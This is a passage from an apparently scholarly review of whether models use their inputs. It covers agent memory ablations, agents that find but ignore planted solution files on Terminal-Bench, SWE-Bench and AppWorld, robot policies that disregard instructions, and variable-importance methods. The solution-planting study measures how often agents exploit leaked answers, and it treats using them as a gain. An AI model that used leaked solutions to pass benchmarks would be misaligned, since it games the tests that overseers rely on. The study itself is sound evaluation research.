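With GPT-4o in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, emptying or replacing the raw records substantially lowered success on most tasks, while altering the lessons usually had little effect. The pattern was the same in ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

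With its memory intact, G-Memory running the model Qwen3-235B-A22B succeeded on 78.4% of tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld. Success fell to 47.8% when records of unrelated tasks replaced the reference examples, which came from outside the agents' own runs. Emptying the records that the agents had collected themselves lowered success by 6.8 points. Replacing the lessons with symbols lowered success to 77.6%, a difference of one task in 134. The 30.6-point drop from replacing the reference examples may include harm from copying the wrong actions, so it could be larger than the benefit of those examples.

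ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so raw records can't overshadow them. Deleting the lessons lowered the success of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four groups of website tasks, so having them helped. But corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and symbols worked about as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. The benefit therefore seems to be mostly a placebo gain, which the paper suggests comes from the presence or style of a block of text. Similarly, the markers around latent tokens preserved much of a gain without the content between them.

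This result is less certain because the groups were small and the corruption was mild. With 106 to 187 tasks per group, the standard error of a single success rate can be nearly 5 points, so the test could miss a modest contribution from the content. In the published example, error codes replace a few words, but an agent could still read and follow the advice to look up a person's exact name.

### Why the lessons had little effect

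One of the paper's three explanations is that the lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. To examine this, the researchers collected website tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, they attributed 79.2% of these failures to distraction from the goal, 12.5% to premature conclusions and 8.3% to wrong assumptions about the page. For Gemini on map tasks, they attributed half to premature conclusions.

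In one case, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. An agent given stored lessons searched, decided the results were irrelevant, cited a lesson about incomplete search results, and reported that it had found no chargers. Without the lessons, the agent listed several chargers with their prices.

Failures like this suggest that agents do use the lessons. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, replacing them may barely change the average success rate. The paper defines faithful use as a change in behaviour, but its main results are success rates, which can miss such changes. Some of the failures could also be due to chance, because an agent may act differently when it repeats a task.

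Another explanation is that the models give too little weight to the lessons. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each part of the prompt would affect the output. The lessons had little influence in any layer, the raw records had a moderate influence, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers. The researchers took these measurements just before the agent's final action, when general advice about approaching a task may matter least.

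The last explanation is that models can do some tasks from knowledge they already have. On two sets of questions that require several facts, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with its memory intact. When the memory was altered in seven different ways, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. Each set had only 100 questions, so none of these differences is clear. The paper doesn't report a score on these questions without stored experience, so the memory may not have helped at all. If it didn't, there is no gap between benefit and use to explain.

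### Solutions that agents find and ignore

An agent can also fail to use information that would help it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. For Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), they put the solution in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with ten attempts at each task.

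| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Tried to open or run it | Success without a solution available | Success with one available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

"Saw" means that the file name or the command's description appeared in the agent's context. Two other models, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, also saw the solutions far more often than they opened them.

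To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' written reasoning in attempts where they saw a solution but didn't use it. It found no case of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 96.8% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, it didn't mention the solution in 50.0% and mentioned it without acting on it in 44.6%. But written reasoning can leave out what influences a model, so this doesn't rule out that the model learned in training to avoid ready-made answers.

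The model could use the file. When the prompt told it to find and run the solution, it did so in 95.0% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, and its success rate rose to 81.7%. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of attempts in which it opened the solution from 11.1% to 37.1%.

Training and tools can make agents less likely to investigate. On AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks called the solution command in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the same base model fine-tuned on a broader range of tasks. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution 17.4% of the time without a file-editing tool and 11.3% of the time with one, while its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9% with the tool.

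Engländer and colleagues conclude that the set-ups that most encourage agents to investigate also perform best on the original benchmarks. This holds for the prompts they compared but not for the editing tool, because it also raised success on the original SWE-Bench tasks, where there was no solution to find.

### Drawing attention to information

A small prompt can make an agent more likely to use what it has seen. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the solution on Terminal-Bench, Engländer and colleagues inserted a message asking it to consider whether any of its observations were relevant to the task, without naming the solution file. The share of attempts in which the agent opened the solution rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, and the success rate rose from 55.9% to 60.0%.

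A more conspicuous file name had no such effect. On SWE-Bench, the agent opened a file in 7.0% of attempts when it had a name that marked it as the solution to this specific task and the file to read first, compared with 8.4% when it was called "SOLUTION.sh". Prompting the agent to reflect therefore worked better than labelling the information more clearly, although the two tests used different benchmarks and tools.

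Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, report a larger effect of emphasis. They gave agents a causal graph, which describes how parts of a system affect one another, such as payment and shipping in an online shop. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, agents with the correct graph succeeded in 45% of tasks. Highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised this to 75% with the same graph. When the graph was instead learned from recorded interactions, highlighting raised success from 45% to 60%.

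Song and Cai take this as evidence that information has to be prominent when the agent makes a decision. But they don't report testing an agent with the highlighted goal and no graph, and a reminder of the goal might help such an agent just as much. Better evidence that the agent uses the graph is that the correct one had no advantage before the highlighting and a 15-point advantage afterwards. They don't say how many tasks this test had. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 tasks, and the advantage would then be only three tasks.

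Song and Cai's results on ALFWorld also suggest that supplying correct information is not enough. Agents given the correct graph completed 42.5% of the 134 tasks, and agents given no graph completed 41.8%, a difference of one task. Their full system, which works out the graph itself and uses it to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out, reached 49.6%. Agents with hand-written notes on the structure of the task but no checks reached 45.5%, so the checks may account for only part of the improvement.

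## Instructions and action history given to robot policies

Robots also receive written instructions, but a robot could complete its task without following them. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and produces motor commands, usually a short sequence at a time. Most of these models, including π0.5, the policy from the can-lifting experiments, start from a vision-language model and learn by imitating demonstrations. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, the best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. A robot could also reach that score by recognising the scene and repeating what the demonstrator did there.

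### Training without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that never received instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the standard model with instructions, so instructions improved the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points.

Lian and colleagues trace this to how people collect robot data. An operator typically repeats one task many times in one scene, so a cabinet in the picture almost always means "open the cabinet". Let v be the image, l the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the image is known, has an upper limit:

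I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene has only one task, H(l | v) is zero, and the instruction can't help a model predict the demonstrator's action. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

In three of LIBERO's task sets (Spatial, Object and Long), the scene identifies the task. In the fourth, Goal, all ten tasks share one scene. A model trained without instructions scored 86.0% to 99.6% on the first three sets but only 9.8% on Goal, where the standard model scored 97.4%.

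Lian and colleagues conclude that standard models often ignore language. Their experiment can't establish this, because the model they tested received no instructions. The benefit of instructions was also small only in some tests. In simulated scenes that looked unlike the training data, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard model succeeded in 55.2% of attempts.

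### Empty and irrelevant instructions

Other experimenters changed the instructions given to trained models. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three models an empty instruction. *DERAIL* (2026) reports tests with the instruction "remain still", which still counted an attempt as a success if the robot completed the original task. The table shows success rates. With normal instructions, all three models scored between 85% and 99% on every set.

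| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Empty | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | "Remain still" | 58.4% | 96.2% | 77.4% | 9.2% |
| π0.5 | Empty | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0.5 | "Remain still" | 67.4% | 66.6% | 75.6% | 12.8% |
| π0 | Empty | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| π0 | "Remain still" | 26.2% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 1.6% |

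When the five models in *DERAIL* were told to "remain still" on Goal, they completed the original task in 1.6% to 12.8% of trials. A model that ignored its instruction would have kept its usual score of 96% to 98%, so these low scores are evidence of strong use. They don't show that the robots stood still, because a robot that always performed the same one of the ten tasks would score 10%. OpenVLA-OFT does something close to this when its instruction is gibberish, turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

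Fang and colleagues write that all three models retained high performance without language, but π0 averaged only 18.5%. It failed most of the Object tasks, although the model trained without instructions could solve them from the scene alone. π0 therefore depends on receiving a suitable instruction even where it is redundant. An empty instruction may also be off-distribution, which could explain some of the drop in performance.

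### Instructions that conflict with the scene

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. In many of them, they kept the starting scene but replaced the instruction for the task it suggested with one for another task that was possible there. They recorded which task the robot completed.

On Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the robot completed the instructed task in 97% of these episodes. On Object, where the arrangement of objects identifies the task, it completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%. These results came from separately trained versions of the model. A single version trained on all four sets gave similar results, following the swapped instruction in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes.

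With the same parameters, a model can thus follow instructions almost perfectly in one scene and not at all in another. OpenVLA-OFT uses the instruction in the Goal scene but not in the Object scenes, so any claim that a model does not use the instruction should specify the situations it covers.

Whether a policy uses its instruction can even change within an episode. In another experiment, *DERAIL* changed the instruction while the robot was working on a Goal task. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of attempts when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% when it came after 25. The new task is also physically harder after a later change, because the robot may already have moved something. But in some states with the gripper close to an object, the model produced nearly the same movement under four different instructions.

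The training procedure also matters. When Xie and Alanwar repeated the Object test with π0.5, the model completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction clearly influenced this model, but often it only disrupted the usual task.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a model ignore its instructions by making them redundant. They trained a new version of OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image. Each task had its own colour, so the square alone identified the task. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the robot followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the robot completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes, about the rate expected by chance.

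Redundancy therefore doesn't determine which of two sufficient inputs a model will use. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the model could already read instructions when this training began, so it fitted the demonstrations without learning about the square. In the Object scenes, the model may likewise have already been able to use the layout. They tested only three of the LIBERO sets and acknowledge that the link between redundancy and use across those sets is a correlation.

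### Failure to obey and inability to act

A robot may also fail to follow a new instruction because it can't perform the task. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, many involving objects that had only been in the background during training. π0.5 completed 13.2% of them and OpenVLA-OFT 0.4%. Inability explains some of these failures, but π0.5 completed the scene's original task instead in 60.9% of attempts, and OpenVLA-OFT did so in 78.6%.

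For one group of these tasks, Fang and colleagues kept the new instruction but removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in that scene. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore perform some of the tasks they had failed, and had failed them because they went for the familiar object instead.

A method for improving obedience gives further evidence that the instruction has some effect. At each step, it computes the action with the instruction and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

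action = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Setting ω above 1 strengthens the influence of the instruction. Without retraining, this raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the instructed object from 30.8% to 40.5%. If the instruction had no influence on the movement, raising ω would have no effect.

### Instructions that are encoded without governing action

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the instruction inside the network. In the Object scenes, they asked the models for a different object that was visible and within reach. Four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Results were similar when two of the models controlled real robots, with π0.5 going for the original object in 80.8% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

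Yet probes could identify the requested object from the internal states of both models almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the probes read the network at the positions of the instruction's words, one of which names the object. An analysis of π0.5 in *DERAIL* found that the differences between instructions persisted through the part of the network that processes language but became much weaker in the part that generates the movement.

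When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success at the original Object task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7. Both models therefore use the instruction without reliably obeying it, since it rarely determines which object they pick up.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the model's internal states grouped mainly by the object named in the instruction before further training on robot demonstrations, and that states in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene afterwards. They note that this change is consistent with the robots' behaviour but does not establish what causes that behaviour.

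The reverse test keeps the instruction and changes the image. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". With the matching image, the model moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. This fell to 63% without an image and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, below the 50% expected from chance. When the model appeared to follow instructions in normal operation, it was therefore relying largely on the image.

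### How a policy learns to copy

Instructions in the Object scenes have little effect because something else already predicts the demonstrator's action. An added input can also cause problems by predicting that action too well. The driving policy described earlier learned to brake only when the brake light was on, although the light was an effect of the expert's choice to brake, not its cause. De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion.

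Past actions create the same problem. Suppose a recording of an expert driver has 1,000 moments, and the driver starts or stops braking at 20 of them. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the expert at the other 980, or 98% of the time. Learning to recognise pedestrians is much harder and would correct at most the remaining 20, so training can easily produce a policy that just copies the previous action. Testing the policy on more recordings won't reveal the fault, because the previous action in those recordings still comes from the expert.

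On the road, the action history comes from the policy's own actions. The car sets off without braking, and the policy continues not to brake at every step, even when a pedestrian appears. The 20 moments the policy got wrong in the recording included every moment when the driver decided to brake.

A hazard causes the expert to brake, and braking turns on the light. As *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) points out, the hazard is therefore a common cause of the light and of the braking that follows. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference between correlation and cause in two formulas:

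P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

The first is the probability that the expert is braking when the light happens to be on. The second is the probability that the expert is braking when someone switches the light on by hand, which is what "do" means here. Switching it on doesn't change whether the expert brakes. The confused policy would brake in both cases. Changing the light therefore shows that the policy relies heavily on an input that the expert doesn't use at all.

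### Why strong use can accompany a negative benefit

Training without the light forces the policy to find another way to predict braking, and the road is the only source left. Suppose that the resulting policy brakes for 90% of hazards, as does one trained and tested with random light signals. The policy with the real light never brakes, because its light never comes on. If an experimenter feeds it light signals from random moments in the expert's recordings, and the light is on in 20% of them, it brakes for 20% of hazards. The benefit then divides as follows:

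0 − 90 = (90 − 90) + (20 − 90) + (0 − 20)

The placebo gain is zero, the training part is −70 and the use part is −20. Most of the harm occurs in training, when the policy can rely on the light instead of learning about the road. If the light were covered afterwards, the policy would still never brake. A removal test that measured only driving performance would therefore find no change, even though switching the light on would make the car brake every time.

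In de Haan and colleagues' experiments on two control tasks with simple numerical inputs, the comparison policies received random noise in place of the previous action. All the networks had the same design, so a larger network can't explain why policies did worse with the real action.

They also cite results from simulated driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove worse. It covered about half the distance the other policy did, needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6.

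Their remedy was to train one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the task itself and keep those that earned more reward. After tens of trial episodes on the two control tasks, this method performed almost as well as policies that were not given the previous action. In Pong, where a number on the screen showed the previous action, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

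### History in recent robot policies

According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still see only the current observation, partly because adding earlier ones often makes them worse. Researchers call the tendency to repeat past actions the copycat problem. It can occur even when past actions aren't a separate input, since a policy can infer them from a series of images.

More data may not stop action history from making a robot policy worse. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, so the policies could not memorise a fixed set. Policies that also saw the previous 24 states predicted the demonstrated actions more accurately but could perform the task worse. Park and Levine suggest that these policies may copy past actions, or that a longer input may give them more ways to encounter something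 unfamiliar once they act on their own, but they do not settle the question. The demonstrations came from a program designed to move like a person, so the result may not fully apply to human data.

*WorldToken* (2026) compares the two kinds of test. Fifty trained policies normally saw ten time steps of history. Cutting this to one or two steps at test time lowered the success rate of all 50, so every policy depended on the longer history. But policies trained with short histories from the start recovered much of the loss, so much of that dependence was learned in training and not required by the task.

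A robot's readings of its own position show a similar pattern, although the evidence comes from different policies. *DERAIL* froze these readings at their initial values, and average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 41.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 7.9% for π0. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead trained policies without the readings. This raised average success on real robots from 0% to 85% when the height of the set-up changed and from 6% to 64% when horizontal positions changed. They explain that policies with the readings tend to replay the paths from their training. Replaying those paths helps only while objects stay where they were in the demonstrations, so the measured harm applies to new positions.

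Relying heavily on history can help a policy. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), the stored history indicates which target the robot should choose. When the experimenters replaced it with history from an episode with the opposite target, each policy failed all 48 attempts and went for the other episode's target every time. A replacement test gives the same kind of result for this memory as for the brake light, so it can't distinguish helpful use from harmful use.

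The same history can also help a policy at one moment and harm it at another. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that navigate by following instructions. While the agents were on the right route, replacing their history with one from another scene lowered success by 6 to 20 points, depending on the policy. After they had strayed from the route, keeping their real history lowered success by 13.2 points, and using a history from another scene lowered it by 12.5. Random noise of the same length lowered it by 7.7 points, so more than half of the harm did not depend on what the history contained.

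## Retraining, removal and replacement answer different questions

Trained robot policies failed when their position readings were frozen, yet policies trained without such readings handled new positions better. Both results can be true because retraining lets a model adapt to the missing information, while removal and replacement test a model that is already trained. Statisticians study both questions as "variable importance" and disagree about which tests to trust.

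### What each test estimates

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call the retraining test leave-one-covariate-out ("covariate" is another word for an input). They fit one predictor to all the inputs and another to the same examples without input j, then compare the errors on a new case:

Δⱼ = |Y − μ₋ⱼ(X)| − |Y − μ(X)|

Here Y is the correct answer, μ(X) is the full predictor's estimate, and μ₋ⱼ(X) is the estimate without input j. Input j's importance is the mean or median of Δⱼ over many cases. In one simulation, only five of 500 inputs affected the answer, and an automatic selection method kept those five and twelve others. Leaving out any of the five clearly raised the median error, while leaving out any of the twelve made little difference.

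Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define an ideal version. Let V(f) be the accuracy, or some other score, of a prediction rule f. Let f* be the best possible rule and f*₋ⱼ the best rule that ignores input j. Then:

importance of j = V(f*) − V(f*₋ⱼ)

This formula contains no trained model, so it describes the data. Unlike a measured benefit, this importance can't be negative. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that if both predictors are optimal by a standard measure of error, a nonzero value means the input contains information about the answer that the other inputs lack.

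Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is a replacement test. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

where xᵢ is an example, x̃ᵢ is the same example with input j taken from another one at random, and L is the loss, a measure of error. The trained model f is the same in both terms. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio that they call model reliance:

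MR(f) = (loss with input j switched between examples) / (loss with the original inputs)

A value of 1 means that switching the input leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Removal works the same way, except that every example receives the same constant in place of the input.

### Two thermometers that always agree

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a model predicts how much electricity a building needs for cooling from two thermometers, t₁ and t₂, that always give the same reading. In suitable units, the readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and electricity use equals the reading plus noise with variance 0.1. Every model of the form

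f = a t₁ + (1 − a) t₂

makes the same predictions on real data, whatever the value of a. Shuffling t₁ adds 2a² to the mean squared error, and fixing t₁ at its average adds a².

| Model | Normal error | Retrained without t₁ | t₁ shuffled | t₁ fixed at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| ½t₁ + ½t₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| t₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3t₁ − 2t₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.1 | 9.1 |

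Retraining gives t₁ an importance of zero, and it would give t₂ the same. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that this happens to any two perfectly correlated variables, even highly predictive ones. Leaving out both thermometers and retraining would raise the error to 1.1. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend leaving out correlated inputs in pairs as well as one at a time.

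An owner who wants to save the price of a thermometer can leave one out and retrain the model without losing accuracy. But if t₁ breaks while a model is running, the owner needs to know which thermometer that model uses, because a model that uses only t₁ will fail and one that uses only t₂ will work as before.

Fisher and colleagues call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among these models. For the thermometers, that range starts at 1 and has no upper limit.

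They applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't examine COMPAS itself, so they studied models that predicted its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they studied relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

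### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe a related dispute about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method reveals a model's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with its average effect on the prediction. At each step it averages over the inputs not yet revealed. The *interventional* version draws values for these inputs without regard to the revealed ones, while the *observational* version draws values that are likely given the revealed ones.

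Suppose both thermometers show 1. For the model that reads only t₁, the interventional version credits t₁ with 1 and t₂ with 0. The observational version credits each with ½, because knowing t₂ reveals t₁.

Critics object that the observational version gives importance to inputs the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version also gave importance to body mass index, which was not in the model. That would mislead someone who wants to change the model's decision. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's characteristics by the observational and interventional methods, then set them to average values in the order each method gave. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more.

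Critics of the interventional version object that it tests the model on impossible combinations of inputs. Its results can also depend on which of several interchangeable inputs the model uses, which matters little to a scientist studying the world. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only a few inputs from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Crediting an unused input can also help to detect bias, since inputs that correlate with a characteristic the designers excluded may make the model depend on it indirectly.

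Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and that most attempts to explain a model should be true to the model. Their loan experiment gives this little independent support, because for a linear model the interventional ranking almost by definition finds the changes that affect the prediction most. The gene result depended on the lasso. When they trained a model that spreads weight across correlated genes, the interventional ranking worked about as well as the observational one. Training that model took seconds, while the observational method took six hours of computation.

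If the question is whether a model uses an input, it is a mistake to credit a thermometer whose reading doesn't affect its output. But every test that changes one input and keeps the rest is still open to the objection that it can create impossible combinations of inputs.

### Inputs that could never occur

Suppose a medical model receives a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Pregnant men fall outside the data distribution, so a rise in error may have little to do with lost information.

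In simulations with ten inputs whose true effects were known, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the same effect as three independent inputs. Permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above those three in both random forests and neural networks, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. Linear models produced the correct ranking.

A simpler simulation shows why. The answer depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with it, so the data contained no cases with one high and the other low. The forest learned to respond to x₁ where there were data, but its predictions also varied with x₂ in the empty regions, because each tree extrapolated from the nearest cases. Shuffling x₂ moved many test cases into those regions, so x₂ appeared important even though it had no effect on the answer. Neural networks trained on similar data gave different predictions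 from one another in the empty regions.

The forest does depend on x₂ in those regions, so the test describes the trained function correctly. But it doesn't show that x₂ affects predictions for ordinary cases. Dependence in the empty regions matters only if real inputs could fall there, for example because of a broken sensor. The zeros that replaced Monet's latent tokens may have caused a similar problem.

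### Removing and retraining

One remedy is to let a model learn from the altered inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to compare methods for estimating which pixels matter to an image classifier. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour in all training and test images, then trained new networks from scratch. They called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and counted a larger fall in accuracy as evidence for a better ranking. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

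A control experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how much retraining can change the result. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network was 76.68% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the necessary information. The original network may still have used the missing pixels, since the new networks could have learned to work with what was left. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one it is meant to explain, and that redundancy can hide an input's importance.

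Hooker and colleagues used artificial data in which four of 16 inputs contained a signal and all 16 contained a shared disturbance. When they removed the 12 inputs without the signal, a linear model quickly lost accuracy, but a retrained model lost none. They treat the original model's loss of accuracy as misleading. But the best linear rule uses those 12 inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore very probably used them, and retraining hid that use because the remaining four inputs are enough to cancel the disturbance.

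A ROAR score can also improve for reasons unrelated to any model. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the network, yet when Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. One reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in patches. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after losing half the pixels at random positions but only 28% after losing half of each image as one random rectangle.

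### Replacing an input with a plausible value

Another remedy keeps the trained model but draws the replacement from values that are plausible given the other inputs. The medical model would then never receive a pregnant man. For a linear model in which input j has coefficient β, results from Hooker and Mentch give the approximate increase in squared error per example:

- shuffling: 2β² × Var(xⱼ)
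- conditional replacement: 2β² × Var(xⱼ | other inputs)
- retraining without the input: β² × Var(xⱼ | other inputs)

Var(xⱼ | other inputs) is the variation in input j that the other inputs can't predict. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.9, it is 19% of input j's full variance. Conditional replacement therefore behaves much like retraining, apart from a factor of two. In simulations, Hooker and Mentch found that the two methods also ranked inputs similarly for random forests and neural networks.

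This similarity is also the method's main drawback. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional replacement can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated inputs. For the thermometers, the only plausible replacement for t₁ is its original value, so the test detects no dependence on t₁ in any of the four models, even the one that uses only t₁.

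The other drawback is having to model how the inputs depend on one another. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert each input to a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the result back. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes the data, which roughly means that the inputs are jointly normal after the conversion. Images and text are much harder to model this way.

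### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, keep the trained model and look for the constant that disrupts it least. They mostly study components inside a network, but the method also applies to an input such as a token's embedding, the vector that represents it. Let M(X) be the model's normal output, and let M(X, a) be its output when the component has the fixed value a. The optimal constant and the resulting loss are

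a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Δ_opt = E[L(M(X, a*), M(X))]

where E is the average over inputs and L measures how far the altered output is from the model's normal output.

The main result is that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss than Δ_opt. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of the losses those constants would cause, which can't be lower than the smallest loss a constant can cause.

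Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information about the current case. *Spoofing* adds false or contradictory information, so that the model treats the case as a different one or as one unlike any it has processed before. Every replacement that is independent of the input deletes all the information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above Δ_opt to spoofing. In the thermometer example, the best constant is the average reading. Replacing t₁ with this constant raises the error of the model that reads only t₁ to 1.1, the error achievable without a thermometer. Shuffling raises it to 2.1, because the model uses false readings as if they were correct.

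The method was tested on GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant increased the loss 11.1% as much as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using its average value, and 17.7% as much as using values from other sentences. By this measure, most of the components' apparent importance in the usual tests came from spoofing.

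The method has to search for each constant by gradual optimisation. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because a component may have no value that is neutral for the network. But unlike conditional replacement, the method distinguishes the four thermometer models.

### Three answers about the same rewards

Researchers sometimes train a model to predict people's choices and then alter its inputs to learn what the people relied on. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this inference on simulated participants whose decision rule was known. In one task, each participant chose 200 times among four options whose rewards drifted. In one condition, participants usually picked the option they had learned to value most from past rewards and otherwise chose at random.

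The predictors were a fine-tuned LLaMA language model and two neural networks trained from scratch: a GRU (which reads a sequence one step at a time) and a Transformer. Xie scored them by the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual choice. Lower is better, and random guessing among four options scores 1.386. LLaMA scored 0.392 with past choices and rewards, and 0.475 when trained on choices alone, so including rewards improved the score by only 0.083.

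Xie also gave the trained predictors another participant's rewards while keeping the past choices the same, and made the same change to the input of the program that had generated the choices.

| | Own rewards | Another participant's rewards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.870 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.084 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.194 |
| Generating program | 0.356 | 2.423 | 2.067 |

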